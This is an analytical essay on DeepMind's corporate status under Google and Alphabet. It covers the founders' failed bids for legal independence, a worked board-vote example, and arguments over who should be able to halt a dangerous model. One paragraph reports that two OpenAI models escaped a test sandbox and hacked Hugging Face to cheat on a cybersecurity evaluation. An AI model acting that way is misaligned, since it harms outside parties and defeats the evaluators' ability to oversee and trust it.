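# Parent technology companies overriding safety governance at their AI research subsidiaries

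## DeepMind, its owner and the meaning of an override

DeepMind is an artificial intelligence laboratory in London that has belonged to Google or its parent company since 2014. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in November 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Its best-known results are AlphaGo, the first program to beat a professional player at the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and earned Hassabis a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry. It also builds Gemini, the family of models used in Google's chatbot and parts of its search engine.

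DeepMind is also the main case in a dispute about who controls dangerous technology inside a company. Some AI laboratories began with safety as a stated aim and now belong to much larger technology companies, which can refuse, close or absorb the bodies meant to restrain the laboratories' work. DeepMind's leaders spent years asking for a legal structure that Google could not undo by itself, and Google ended the talks in 2021. Whether DeepMind could stop a system today if Google wanted to release it depends on a few easily missed distinctions.

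The founders were concerned with safety because they wanted to build a general-purpose system, and a system useful for almost anything could also do harm in almost any field. Legg had already written a doctoral thesis called *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008). Time's *DeepMind’s CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He’s Urging Caution* describes Hassabis's belief that AGI will be an "epoch-defining" technology, on the scale of electricity. It also gives an example of the danger from narrower systems, in which researchers building an AI to design new drugs found that it could easily design deadly chemicals instead.

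The founders also needed money for salaries and a great deal of computing power. Facebook and Elon Musk courted DeepMind before Google confirmed the purchase on 26 January 2014. Reported prices ranged from $400 million to $650 million.

### Who owns whom

A parent company, or owner, holds enough of another company's shares to appoint and remove its directors. Alphabet, the holding company above Google, owns about 14% of the rival laboratory Anthropic but is not its parent, because a stake of that size does not let a shareholder choose the board alone. A wholly owned subsidiary is a separate legal company whose shares all belong to one parent. It has its own directors, files its own accounts and can sign contracts in its own name. A division is a group of people and a budget inside a company, with no legal existence of its own, and the company's managers can merge, rename or close it by internal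 decision.

DeepMind has features of both a subsidiary and a division, which causes much of the confusion about its status. The legal company, DeepMind Technologies Limited, is a wholly owned subsidiary. Google DeepMind is the name Google has used since April 2023 for the combined staff of DeepMind and Google Brain, formerly a research team inside Google. In day-to-day management, that unit works much like a division. Its head is a Google senior vice president who reports to Sundar Pichai, chief executive of both Google and Alphabet.

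DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 list a single ordinary share, which carries the only vote. DeepMind Holdings Limited owns that share, Google LLC is an intermediate parent, and Alphabet is the ultimate owner. According to Companies House's *Company Overview for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED*, an entry in the UK's company register, DeepMind Holdings has held the right to appoint or remove the directors since November 2019. Alphabet held that right directly before then. Pichai runs both Google and Alphabet, so it makes little difference to who can stop a model whether one calls Google or Alphabet the owner.

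The rest of the accounts show how little of the laboratory is inside the legal company. It had two directors in 2024, Kenneth Yi and Valentine Bohan, neither of them a founder. Other Alphabet companies employ the whole workforce. All of its £1,325 million in revenue came from the group as payment for research and development, and the directors relied on a written assurance of financial support from Google LLC. They also wrote that the 2023 merger with Google Brain, the largest reorganisation in the laboratory's history, "had no impact on the operations of the company". This makes sense if the legal company mostly charges other Alphabet companies for research while managers elsewhere in the group decide what the researchers do. The company still exists, and in July 2026 Bohan approved its latest filing on how quickly it pays suppliers (*Published reports*, 2026).

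The main dates are these:

- November 2010: Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman founded DeepMind.
- January 2014: Google bought it, with a promise of an ethics board.
- October 2015: Google reorganised under a new parent, Alphabet, and DeepMind became a sister company of Google.
- March and April 2019: Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC) on 26 March and ended it on 4 April.
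- April 2021: Google ended the talks on an independent structure for DeepMind.
- April 2023: Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, and Hassabis led the combined unit.
- April 2024: Google moved its Responsible AI teams from Google Research into Google DeepMind.
- February 2025: Alphabet dropped a published pledge that had ruled out uses of AI "likely to cause harm".
- June 2025: Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's technology chief, became Google's chief AI architect and began reporting to Pichai as well as to Hassabis, according to Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025).
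- August 2026: Hassabis became chair and gave up daily management to Kavukcuoglu, as Pichai and Hassabis, in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, told staff.
- September 2026: the month Google set for moving DeepMind's AI responsibility team into its global affairs organisation.

### Autonomy is not independence

People who describe DeepMind as "independent" within Google can mean either operational autonomy or legal independence. Operational autonomy is the freedom to run daily work, which the owner grants and can withdraw. Legal independence means that a charter, a contract or another shareholder protects the laboratory's decision rights, so the owner cannot withdraw them without someone else's consent.

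DeepMind has had a lot of autonomy. Alba and Love (2023) reported in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* that its staff worked for years on ideas with no direct use in Google's products. Alphabet counted the laboratory among its "Other Bets", the category for investments with less immediate impact. From 2023 it counted DeepMind in its corporate costs instead, because Alphabet's other businesses were now using the technology. The accounting change didn't take away anyone's powers, but it shows which way Alphabet was moving. Neither that change nor the merger with Brain needed the consent of anyone outside the group.

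The directors' report describes the same kind of freedom more formally. Management makes day-to-day operational decisions under delegated authority and reports to the Alphabet board on research collaborations and compliance. The subsidiary's own directors get the information that has gone to Alphabet. Delegated authority is real while it lasts, and a laboratory can do years of good safety work under it, but it gives the laboratory no way to stop the owner from withdrawing it.

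DeepMind's leaders sought legal independence in their talks with Google, which they called Project Mario internally. The options included a partial spinout. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), the talks ended with a decision that an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work. Such a board may be careful and well informed, but it still leaves the owner reviewing its own subsidiary.

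By contrast, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left in August 2026 to co-found Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Alphabet is a founding investor and will supply computing power, so it will presumably have some influence. Dean nonetheless said that being outside a public company leaves room for decisions that are not purely in the company's financial interest (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). DeepMind's founders had wanted that sort of room while keeping Google's money and computers.

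### What counts as an override

Safety governance means the rules, bodies and people that decide whether an AI system is safe enough to build, release or keep running. Some of these bodies are advisory, meaning they can give opinions but cannot compel anyone to follow them. A halt is a decision to stop training, releasing or running a system on safety grounds. An override happens when the owner defeats a safety decision, or removes the body or rule that could have led to one.

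That definition covers quite different acts, and they are not equally serious.

The owner can refuse a proposed governance structure, as Google did in 2021. This case stretches the definition of an override the furthest, because the body Google blocked did not yet exist. An owner might also refuse for reasons that have little to do with safety, such as not wanting to give up an expensive asset.

A parent company can dissolve a governance body, as Google did with its advisory council ATEAC after nine days. This matters more if the body could veto decisions than if it could only offer criticism.

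A parent company can absorb a subsidiary into a larger unit. Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain in 2023, with the stated purpose of speeding up its progress in AI. Whether this was an override is debatable, since the head of DeepMind went on to run the merged group. A merger weakens safety governance when the old unit had its own review process or habit of saying no and the new one does not.

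A parent company can rewrite a rule. When Alphabet dropped its pledge on harmful uses in 2025, it did not have to overrule an objection to any particular project. Staff who might have objected later could no longer cite that published rule.

An owner can move the safety staff. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports that a team of about 90 people was to join the part of Google closest to lobbying and public policy, and that some staff feared for its independence. Moving people is not bad in itself. In 2024 Google moved teams the other way so that they would be "closer to where the models are built and scaled", according to its *Building for our AI future*. By that reasoning, distance from model development does some harm, though how much depends on whether the team keeps its access to the models and its say over releases.

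Finally, the owner can overrule a particular halt, knowingly going ahead with a specific system after someone responsible for safety has decided that it must stop. This is by far the strongest form of override, and the one most people imagine when they hear that a company "overrode" its safety team. None of the Google examples above is a case of it. Google refused a structure, closed a council, merged two research groups, changed a policy and reassigned a team, and the evidence falls far short of showing that any of these acts overruled a halt.

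The weaker forms of override also matter, because an owner who has removed everyone able to call a halt never needs to overrule one. If no overruled halt ever comes to light, the owner may respect safety decisions, but it could equally be that the tests never found anything bad enough, or that staff expected to lose and did not ask for a halt. Outsiders usually cannot tell which, because the documents that would settle it are internal.

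### The test case

A conflict could arise when Google reviews a model or product before launch. Google (2026) says that it evaluates a wide array of risks at this stage and that its AI launches go through expert reviews. Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), which credits the Wall Street Journal, reports that the team tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Google also faces commercial pressure. Nolan reported that in August 2026 its next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was months behind its planned June launch.

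In the test case, a laboratory has built a model that its owner wants to launch. Shortly before the launch, the laboratory finds in testing that the model has a dangerous ability, such as giving real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The laboratory's leaders call a halt, but the owner still wants to go ahead.

There are four main views on who should have the last word:

1. The laboratory should, through legal independence that the owner cannot withdraw, because the people who understand the danger best should not need permission to stop.
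2. The owner should, because it pays for the work and has to answer for the consequences.
3. Formal rights matter less than influence, so safety-minded people should hold senior posts inside the owner, where they can shape a decision before it becomes a confrontation.
4. Neither company should be the final judge, and the power to stop a dangerous system should rest with someone the owner cannot dismiss, such as a regulator or a court.

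## The case for a legally independent lab

Suleyman, and Hassabis in DeepMind's early years, thought that Google should not have the final say over a dangerous system, even though it owned the lab that would build it. According to the journalist Parmy Olson (2025), in *Dominavimas*, the Lithuanian edition of her book *Supremacy*, Hassabis and Sam Altman, who runs the rival lab OpenAI, both started out believing that companies like Google and Microsoft shouldn't fully control AI, because such companies put profit ahead of the welfare of humanity. Olson has covered DeepMind for years, and much of what outsiders know about its attempt to break away from Google comes from her.

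The case for legal independence doesn't require Google to be a bad owner. A lab's power to halt a launch matters only when the lab and its owner disagree. If both think a model is too dangerous to launch, an ordinary division could stop it just as well as an independent company could. When they disagree, an arrangement that depends on the owner's goodwill is likely to fail.

A parent company's goodwill can also end when an executive steps down. In a late-2024 interview on the podcast Keen On America, Olson said that Google co-founder Larry Page gave DeepMind a lot of freedom because he trusted Hassabis and believed in AGI himself. When Page later stepped down as chief executive, Hassabis lost his link to the person at the top. DeepMind's freedom had depended on their relationship, and Page's successor had no obligation to continue it, whereas a charter or contract would have remained in force.

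Anyone who wants a rule that binds a lab's owner also has to get it early, before either side knows what the lab's AI is worth. When the founders started DeepMind, a scientist who talked about AGI risked ridicule, and a buyer gave up very little by promising to restrain it. But a working AGI might be worth more than everything else Google owns, so Google would have the most to give up when DeepMind asked it to keep the promise.

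Olson describes two episodes that made the worry more concrete. After AlphaGo beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, Hassabis wanted to move on to other work, but Google wanted another match in China because it hoped the program would help it re-enter the Chinese market. Former employees say Hassabis was uneasy and settled for a match that DeepMind could present as a trial of a new version. The second episode concerned Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme begun in 2017 to use AI for tasks such as recognising objects in military drone video. Google hoped to earn $250 million a year from it, according to emails leaked to The Intercept, and declined to renew the contract only after mass protests by its own staff. DeepMind did not call a halt in either episode, and the China match endangered no one. But staff protests are a poor substitute for a rule, because each new dispute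 needs another successful protest.

The case for independence raises the question of why anyone should trust the laboratory more than its owner. Olson herself asks whether DeepMind's founders wanted to prevent misuse or simply to keep control, and her staffing figures count against them. In 2017 DeepMind's leaders told Wired that their small ethics team would grow to 25 people within a year, but it reached only 15. An unnamed former executive attributed the shortfall to the leaders' preoccupation with leaving Google. In 2020, fewer than a dozen of DeepMind's nearly one thousand employees worked on ethics. Olson uses "ethics" for research into present harms such as bias, so these figures may leave out people who worked on catastrophic risks. Even so, DeepMind had few people studying how its technology should be used, although it wanted the final say over that technology.

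The best reply is that the founders did not ask to have the final say themselves. The two clearest proposals, a nine-member board and a later public-interest company, both gave seats to outsiders. Under this arrangement, the laboratory contributes its knowledge of what the system can do, and the outsiders, whom the owner cannot remove, contribute judgment that neither company has paid for. The merits depend heavily on the details, which changed several times between 2015 and 2021.

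### Nine seats

An opportunity came in October 2015, when Google reorganised under Alphabet. Several projects became separate Alphabet companies, including Waymo, which makes driverless cars, and Verily, a life sciences business. According to Olson, DeepMind's founders heard that DeepMind could become one too.

That alone would have made little difference to a halt, because Alphabet would still have chosen the directors. The founders wanted something with more legal force because the ethics board Google promised at the sale never became a working body, despite a meeting at SpaceX in 2015.

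Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography of Hassabis gives the main account of the bargaining, and Colossus published the chapter on it in March 2026. The 2015 offer was a 3-3-3 board of three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents.

Suppose such a board decides by simple majority, so that five of the nine votes carry a motion. DeepMind's three members want to halt a model and Alphabet's three want to launch it. Each side then needs two of the three independents, so neither company can decide alone, and any two independents who agree can stop the system.

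The choice of independents therefore matters a great deal. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the three has a 70% chance of siding with DeepMind and decides separately. The halt then passes about 78% of the time. If Alphabet fills one of the seats with a reliable ally, DeepMind needs both of the remaining independents, and the chance drops to 49%. These numbers are only rough, because real board members would hear the same briefings and influence one another, but a single appointment friendly to Alphabet can still make a halt much less likely.

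It also matters whether the board needs a majority to stop a launch or to approve one. If one independent director abstains and the rest of the board splits four to four, the model is released under the first rule and held back under the second. A laboratory that is serious about halts should want the second rule, because confusion, absence and delay would then all keep a model from being released.

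The board's independence would also have depended on who could abolish it. Alphabet would still have owned DeepMind, and an owner that can appoint and remove directors can eventually reverse almost any vote by replacing them, unless their seats are protected. How far company law allows such protection is a separate question that affects every structure the two sides discussed.

The negotiations got as far as a term sheet in 2016. A term sheet lists the main points of a deal before lawyers write the contracts, and most of its terms are usually not binding. Pichai, who by then ran Google, objected that November. Google kept the power to stop a DeepMind system, which it had held since the sale.

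### The plan to leave

According to Mallaby, the founders also planned to raise $5 billion from outside investors and leave Google. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), which draws on the biography, reports that Hassabis and Suleyman recruited Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, to pledge $1 billion towards the plan, and that lawyers and bankers spent three years pressing Google to let DeepMind go. Hoffman's pledge gave DeepMind no contractual right to leave.

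This threat was weak, mainly because Google held DeepMind's shares and so controlled the company that owned the code, patents, trained systems and name. The founders could resign, but they could not take the laboratory with them unless Google agreed to sell it. Under English law, employers normally own the rights to what employees create or invent in the course of their job. Researchers who left with the founders would have had to start again from published papers and their own general skill, and Google would have had grounds to sue any who reproduced confidential material.

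Employment contracts also made a mass exit harder. Olson writes that many of the staff had signed strict agreements not to discuss the company's plans or technology, so even organising a departure was risky. They would also have been leaving Google salaries for a company that did not yet exist. Before the 2014 sale, larger technology companies had been offering DeepMind's engineers two or three times their pay, which was one reason the founders sold. A new laboratory would have faced the same competition for staff, with Google now among its rivals.

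The research was also expensive. DeepMind lost £477 million (about $660 million) in 2019, according to The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* (2021). At that rate, Hoffman's $1 billion would have lasted about 18 months, and the full $5 billion about seven and a half years. The money would have run out sooner if DeepMind's income came from Google's group, as all of it did in 2024, because the reported loss already counted that income and DeepMind would have lost it by leaving.

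An independent DeepMind would also have needed to find computers. The early AlphaGo ran on hundreds of machines, while the version that played in China needed only one, with a Google-designed chip. This was good engineering, but it tied DeepMind's best work more closely to Google's hardware.

The threat had some force, because Google had mostly paid for people, and a research laboratory is worth much less after its scientists leave. That may be why Google kept negotiating for years with founders it could have refused. But delay favored Google over the founders, because each success made DeepMind more valuable to Alphabet. Olson makes this point about AlphaGo, whose fame gave the founders more standing but also gave Alphabet more reason to hold on to them.

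If the plan had worked, the power to stop a system would have moved to the new company's board, and ultimately to its investors. People who invest $5 billion usually want board seats and a return. DeepMind would have replaced Google's shareholders with its own, who might have been just as keen to launch a model. The founders tried to design a company with no shareholders, which would avoid that problem.

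### A company without shareholders

Under English law, charities and clubs often take the form of a company limited by guarantee, which has members instead of shareholders. The members usually elect the directors, and each promises to pay a small fixed sum, often £1, if the company is wound up with debts. DeepMind's version, which it called a global interest company, would have had no shareholders and paid no dividends, and a charter would have bound it to the public interest.

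In June 2017 the founders took the staff to Aviemore, a resort in the Scottish Highlands, and told them about the split. Mallaby says about 500 people attended. Olson says more than 300 did and dates the retreat to May, a few weeks after AlphaGo played the Chinese champion Ke Jie. That match ended on 27 May, so June is more likely. The founders compared the new organisation to the United Nations and the Gates Foundation and said the separation would be complete by September.

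Olson's account of the retreat relies on unnamed attendees, who said the staff loved the idea. Employees would keep the pay and comforts of a technology company while working for something closer to a public institution.

The founders told staff to keep the plan secret, even from colleagues. Staff sometimes referred to it by a code name, "watermelon", or discussed it only on encrypted apps such as Signal, and some managers advised them to keep it off Gmail. The secrecy may simply have been meant to hide the plan from Google, which ran the email, though many researchers took it as a sign of how worried their leaders were about misuse of the technology.

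After the split was announced to several hundred people, Google still did not agree to it and sent back the proposal with its own changes marked. September passed without a separation. Hassabis and the other leaders kept telling staff that it was six months away, and after a few repetitions the engineers began to doubt that it would ever happen.

On paper, the global interest company would have given the laboratory the strongest position of any structure in these talks. Its directors would have decided whether to halt a system, and Google could not have voted them out because there would have been no shares to vote. The members would have chosen the directors and held ultimate power, so the laboratory's position would have depended heavily on who the members were and how new ones joined.

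Olson instead writes that Google would have owned some of the shares in the new nonprofit, which can't be true of a company without shares. The founders may have described the plan loosely, or it may have changed between drafts. If Google was going to keep a stake, its power to dismiss the directors would have depended on how many votes the stake carried.

The licence was a bigger gap. Under the plan, DeepMind would have signed an exclusive licence giving Google commercial use of its technology, while DeepMind worked on its wider mission. In the earlier example, a model turns out shortly before launch to help with biological weapons. If DeepMind finds the danger while it still has the only copy, its directors can refuse to hand the model over, provided that the licence does not oblige them to deliver it. If Google already has the model on its own computers, the directors have only the rights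 the licence gives them, such as withdrawing permission and going to court. A halt that takes a year of litigation would achieve little, because the product may have millions of users by then.

According to Olson, Suleyman wanted the new terms with Google to be legally binding, but neither he nor DeepMind's other leaders could explain how that would work in practice. It was unclear, for example, whether DeepMind could sue if Google used DeepMind's AI for military purposes. Singh mentions that DeepMind had drafted rules to keep its tools out of autonomous weapons and surveillance. Olson's sources remember a vaguer exercise. They say DeepMind asked staff to write guidelines against human rights abuses and other "bad purposes", but nobody could say what a bad purpose was. Lawyers could have turned a vague plan in 2017 into a precise contract later. But when the founders presented the plan to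 their staff, no one had answered the hardest question about a halt, which was whether it would apply to a system Google already had.

Even a perfect licence would have covered only what DeepMind made. Google had its own AI researchers, and in 2017 a group of them published the Transformer, the design OpenAI later used to build ChatGPT. Olson told Keen On America that Hassabis was less interested in language models at the time than in training AI through games. If DeepMind had left that September, Google would have kept the Transformer's inventors and the computers. DeepMind's directors could have halted all of DeepMind's models, but Google could still have trained similar ones.

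A defender of the plan would answer that this is an argument for more independent laboratories or outside regulation, not for leaving DeepMind under Google's control. An independent DeepMind could have published its warnings, and Google would have had to launch despite them. That would have been worth something, but much less than the power to stop AGI, which the founders thought they were negotiating for.

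### Fifteen billion dollars

In 2018 another term sheet was drawn up, this time with money in it: Google would give the new organisation $15 billion over ten years. Mallaby and Olson both report the figure, which Olson found while researching her book, and she says that Google signed the document. This is better evidence than exists for most of this story, although the two writers may have spoken to some of the same people.

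The founders wanted well-known public figures on the board and were approaching people such as Al Gore and Barack Obama. Under this design, people with very little to gain from launching a system would have had the power to stop it. A former president doesn't need the fee and would be difficult for Google to pressure. But he would know little about testing AI models and would have to rely on DeepMind's scientists to tell him when something was wrong. Such a board could back the laboratory against Google, but it would be much less useful if the laboratory's own leaders had missed a danger or preferred not to mention it.

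The terms of payment mattered as much as the names. Olson calls the money "a kind of endowment". If Google had paid the whole sum at the start, DeepMind could have halted a model without worrying about next year's budget. If the money was to come in instalments, DeepMind's independence depended on how firmly Google was obliged to keep paying. An owner that can suspend payments during a dispute doesn't need a vote on the board to get its way, because it can wait for the laboratory to run short of money.

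The term sheet's average of $1.5 billion a year was more than twice DeepMind's loss in 2019, so it must have looked like plenty in 2018, but it would not have for long. In 2024 the group paid DeepMind Technologies roughly $1.7 billion for research, more than that yearly average. Axios reports that OpenAI projected losses of $14 billion for 2026 alone, nearly as much as the term sheet allowed DeepMind over ten years.

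To stay near the front of the field, an independent DeepMind would therefore have needed more money well before 2028, from Google or someone else, and the funder could have asked for some of the laboratory's rights in return. Something similar happened to OpenAI. Elon Musk and Altman founded it as a nonprofit, in part because Musk did not want Google to have sole control of AGI, but by Olson's account it then turned to Microsoft because of the cost of its work.

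Dependence on funders seems the most serious weakness in the case for legal independence. A charter can take away an owner's vote, but a laboratory that needs several billion dollars a year will always have somebody it can't risk offending. This doesn't quite defeat the case, because a laboratory that starts with a legal right to halt its work can bargain with that right when money runs low, and its funder has to ask openly for the laboratory to give it up. DeepMind, as a wholly owned subsidiary, has no such right to bargain with.

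### The end of the talks

No contract was ever signed for the $15 billion. The available accounts include little from Google's side and don't establish why it agreed to the terms and later withdrew. Some of the people who had made a deal more likely had left their roles. Page no longer ran the company. Suleyman lost his management role at DeepMind after allegations of bullying and an inquiry by an outside lawyer, took leave, and then became a vice president at Google.

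Olson says that during the Covid pandemic Google's executives told Hassabis that DeepMind could not spin out after all and would instead be tied more closely to Google. She doesn't know which executive made the decision but assumes it was Pichai. Hassabis told the staff on a video call, and Olson says most of them were very disappointed. In the podcast interview she could not remember whether this happened in April 2020 or April 2021, but her May 2021 article in the Wall Street Journal dates the announcement to late April 2021.

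According to the Journal's sources, the founders had argued that no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they were researching. Google answered that a nonprofit structure made no sense given how much money it had put into DeepMind. That is an argument from ownership, and it doesn't show who would make better safety decisions. Google may have had other reasons that it didn't give or that the sources didn't hear. The sources were all unnamed people familiar with the plans, and the pieces by Singh and The Verge summarise the Journal's article, so they don't count as separate confirmation.

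A DeepMind spokesperson told The Verge that over the years the company had "discussed and explored different structures within the Alphabet group" to find the best way to support its long-term research, and that it was proud to have "both operational autonomy and Alphabet's full support". The spokesperson thus confirmed that some kind of talks had taken place, but mentioned only structures inside Alphabet, not a plan to raise money and leave. DeepMind did have operational autonomy, but its founders had asked for legal independence.

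The Advanced Technology Review Council, a group of executives and reportedly Google's highest review board, would now review DeepMind's work. To stop a launch, DeepMind would have to persuade senior colleagues of the people who wanted the launch, whereas under the 3-3-3 board it would have had to win over two outsiders.

Suleyman kept experimenting with company structures. He founded Inflection AI with Hoffman and Karén Simonyan as a public benefit corporation, and in Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023) he described such companies as a way to try out different incentives and forms of governance. By late 2024 he was in charge of AI at Microsoft, where Inflection's charter did not bind him. Hassabis stayed at Google and changed his mind about legal independence, but by July 2026 he wanted an outside body to screen the most advanced models, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis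 Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

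## The case for the owner's last word and the case for influence from inside

Google's stated reason for ending the talks in 2021 was that a nonprofit made no sense after so much spending. There is a much better case for leaving the last word with the owner, though different people have supplied the pieces at different times. Put together, it goes like this:

1. AI is central to Google's products, so halting a model affects Google's whole business.
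2. Google pays for the research, and whoever pays should decide.
3. Google is liable for harm that its products do, and whoever is liable should decide.
4. Independent directors answer to nobody and have interests of their own, so they would be worse judges.
5. A large company has more to lose from an accident than a small laboratory does, so it will be more careful.

### What ownership justifies

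In April 2016, seven months before he objected to DeepMind's term sheet, Pichai told shareholders that the world was moving from mobile first to AI first. If Google was going to use AI in search, advertising and everything else it sold, a board with only three Alphabet members out of nine could hold up most of the company's future products. Few chief executives would agree to that, even if they trusted the other six members.

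Much of this worry is about supply, though, and a contract can guarantee supply while still letting someone stop a particular model. If DeepMind blocked a new Gemini in the test case, people would keep using the old one. Google would lose time against its rivals, which would be expensive but far less serious than losing its business. Dependence on AI also weakens Google's case in one respect, because the more money is at stake in a launch, the more its managers will want to believe that an alarming test result is a mistake.

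The point about payment is harder to dismiss. Under the 2018 term sheet, Google would have funded DeepMind for ten years, perhaps without the power to vote out any director. Its shareholders could fairly have asked what they were getting for the money. An owner normally gets the profits, a say in what the researchers work on and the right to stop paying, but not the right to take risks with other people's lives. Some businesses routinely separate safety decisions from the owner's other rights. An airline owns the aircraft, buys the fuel and loses money when a flight doesn't leave, yet the captain can refuse to take off. The airline still chooses its routes and captains, so ownership remains valuable despite the captain's veto.

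Liability gives the owner a better claim. People who will have to pay for a mistake tend to look harder for it, and it would be odd for a board of outsiders to approve a model and leave Google to face the lawsuits. But this justifies only a veto for Google over launches, so that nobody can expose it to a risk it has refused. It doesn't justify letting Google launch a model that the laboratory wants to stop, because very few people would have grounds to sue over a model that Google never launched. Both companies could hold a veto, so that a launch would need approval from both. Google already had its veto, since it had kept the power to stop a DeepMind system.

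Two vetoes would produce more unnecessary halts than one, and Google would bear most of the cost. As the owner, it could still object to that cost, but it could no longer complain that it had to answer for somebody else's decision.

### Whose incentives are worse

Sergey Brin, who founded Google with Page, objected to independent directors. By Mallaby's account, he thought outsiders' incentives were distorted, and he criticised the panel that had reviewed DeepMind's health work. An executive who decides badly can lose a job or a bonus, but an independent director with a protected seat has much less to fear and may care more about looking principled in public than about getting the decision right.

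Suppose a launch would earn Google $1 billion, with a one in a thousand chance of an accident costing $100 billion. The expected cost is $100 million, a tenth of the gain, so on these numbers the launch is worth it. But the independent director, who gets the same fee either way, has a personal reason to vote no at almost any level of risk. If she votes yes and the accident happens, newspapers will name her for years, whereas hardly anyone will ever learn whether a no vote was wrong.

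Brin was probably right about the direction of that bias. Google's executives are biased the other way, because they own shares and a late product can end a career. The choice between the two groups therefore depends on whose mistakes are worse. Google can usually correct a mistaken halt by launching a few months later, but it can't take back instructions for making a pathogen once somebody has copied them. A delay can also hurt people if the model would have helped doctors. Brin's objection may well be decisive for an ordinary product, but it is much less persuasive when the worst outcome is a catastrophe. A company can also reduce the directors' bias, for instance by giving them fixed terms and requiring them to publish their reasons for a halt.

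Suleyman, now head of Microsoft AI, defends the claim that large companies are more careful. He told Bloomberg (2025) that Microsoft has been around for 50 years, that 90% of S&P 500 companies use it for things like email, and that it earned its reputation by being careful. A start-up with no customers has no such reputation to protect. If it causes a disaster, it goes bankrupt and its founders can start another company.

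A company can lose no more than it owns, but a dangerous model may do far more harm than that. If someone used a model to start an epidemic, most of the dead would be people who had never bought anything from Google, and no court could recover the full cost from Google. An owner that weighs only its own losses will therefore accept more risk than is good for everyone else, even if it is careful to protect itself. In his July 2026 essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis writes that the technology "is going to affect the entire planet", which is hard to reconcile with leaving the decision to the owner of one laboratory.

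An accident in July 2026 harmed an outsider on a small scale. Two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share code, to cheat on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct* (2026). Liability works reasonably well for an accident of that size, because there is an identifiable victim and a company rich enough to pay. It would work much worse for an epidemic. A veto that covered only launches would not have prevented the accident, because it happened during a test.

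Large companies also have more to lose from falling behind. Google's search business gives it a reputation to protect, but also a reason to hurry when a rival's chatbot threatens that business. Size alone doesn't determine which motive will be stronger in a given week. Overall, the owner's argument is a good reason to let Google block the launch of DeepMind's models, but a poor reason to let it launch them over DeepMind's objection.

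### A seat at the table

Hassabis gave up on legal independence for other reasons. Mallaby's biography sets out Hassabis's thinking in 2024 and 2025 and draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with him, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*. Suleyman largely shared his view, although he had once pushed harder than DeepMind's other leaders for a safety board. Both men were looking back on a negotiation they had lost, and people in that position often find reasons why what they wanted wasn't worth having, though those reasons may still be good.

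Hassabis came to doubt that a board would do the right thing in a crisis. OpenAI's board had the sort of legal power that DeepMind's founders wanted, and in November 2023 it used that power to dismiss Altman. But the board couldn't run the laboratory without its staff, most of whom threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days.

That episode shows that a board needs more than legal power, but it does little to show that a laboratory is better off without a board that has such power. A leader who relies on influence also needs the staff's support in a crisis, and the owner can dismiss him before he acts. Hassabis has not given up on boards altogether, since the AI watchdog he proposed in July 2026 would have a majority-independent board, according to Axios. He may see no contradiction, because the watchdog would cover every leading laboratory, and a halt that applied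 to all of them would not let a rival take the market.

Hassabis also thinks that strict limits set years in advance end up in the wrong place. When DeepMind began bargaining, its best-known systems played games. Suleyman says in *Microsoft AI chief* (Herrera, 2026) that models struggled to produce a coherent sentence a few years ago and can now write flawless code and breach computer systems. Anyone listing forbidden systems in 2016 would have had to guess these developments, and a wrong guess in a binding contract is hard to correct.

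This is a good argument against detailed prohibitions, but not against the 3-3-3 board. The board was mainly a way of deciding later, when people would know what a system could do, so changes in the technology would not have made its nine seats obsolete. Flexibility also has the drawback that outsiders will often struggle to tell whether a company changed a limit because it was badly set or because keeping to it had become expensive.

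He also objected to the bargaining itself, because getting terms that would hold even if Google acted in bad faith meant repeatedly raising that possibility. DeepMind's leaders were also lining up outside money and telling staff to keep the plan secret, which gave Google reasons to be suspicious too. Hassabis concluded that the energy he had put into "the trustless negotiation" would do more good if he used it to build trust.

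But companies that trust each other often sign contracts, and usually find it easier to do so before anything has gone wrong. Trust also depends on particular people, as Hassabis found when Page stepped down.

Hassabis thinks a safety-minded leader should earn a part in the owner's decisions. In the test case, the laboratory calls a halt shortly before launch, which is about the worst time to start an argument. A leader in Google's top management could have started a year earlier, by getting money for better safeguards or persuading Pichai to plan a limited release, and this might have prevented the confrontation. Much safety work is undramatic like this, and a veto does little to help with it. A senior insider may also have some say over Google products that DeepMind didn't build, which the founders' licence would not have covered.

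But the leader has to keep delivering good models on time to keep his seat, because Google has good reason to give it to people who do. Each refusal also uses up some of the goodwill that made it possible to refuse. He might sensibly save his influence for a greater danger, and then keep putting off using it for the same reason. He can carry out his most powerful threat, resignation, only once.

If Hassabis is right, a safety-minded leader should still have his seat when the owner is under commercial pressure, for example because its models are late or a rival is ahead. There should also be some cases in which Google gave up money or time for safety because he asked. A leader fails this test if he keeps his seat by never objecting or loses it soon after he objects.

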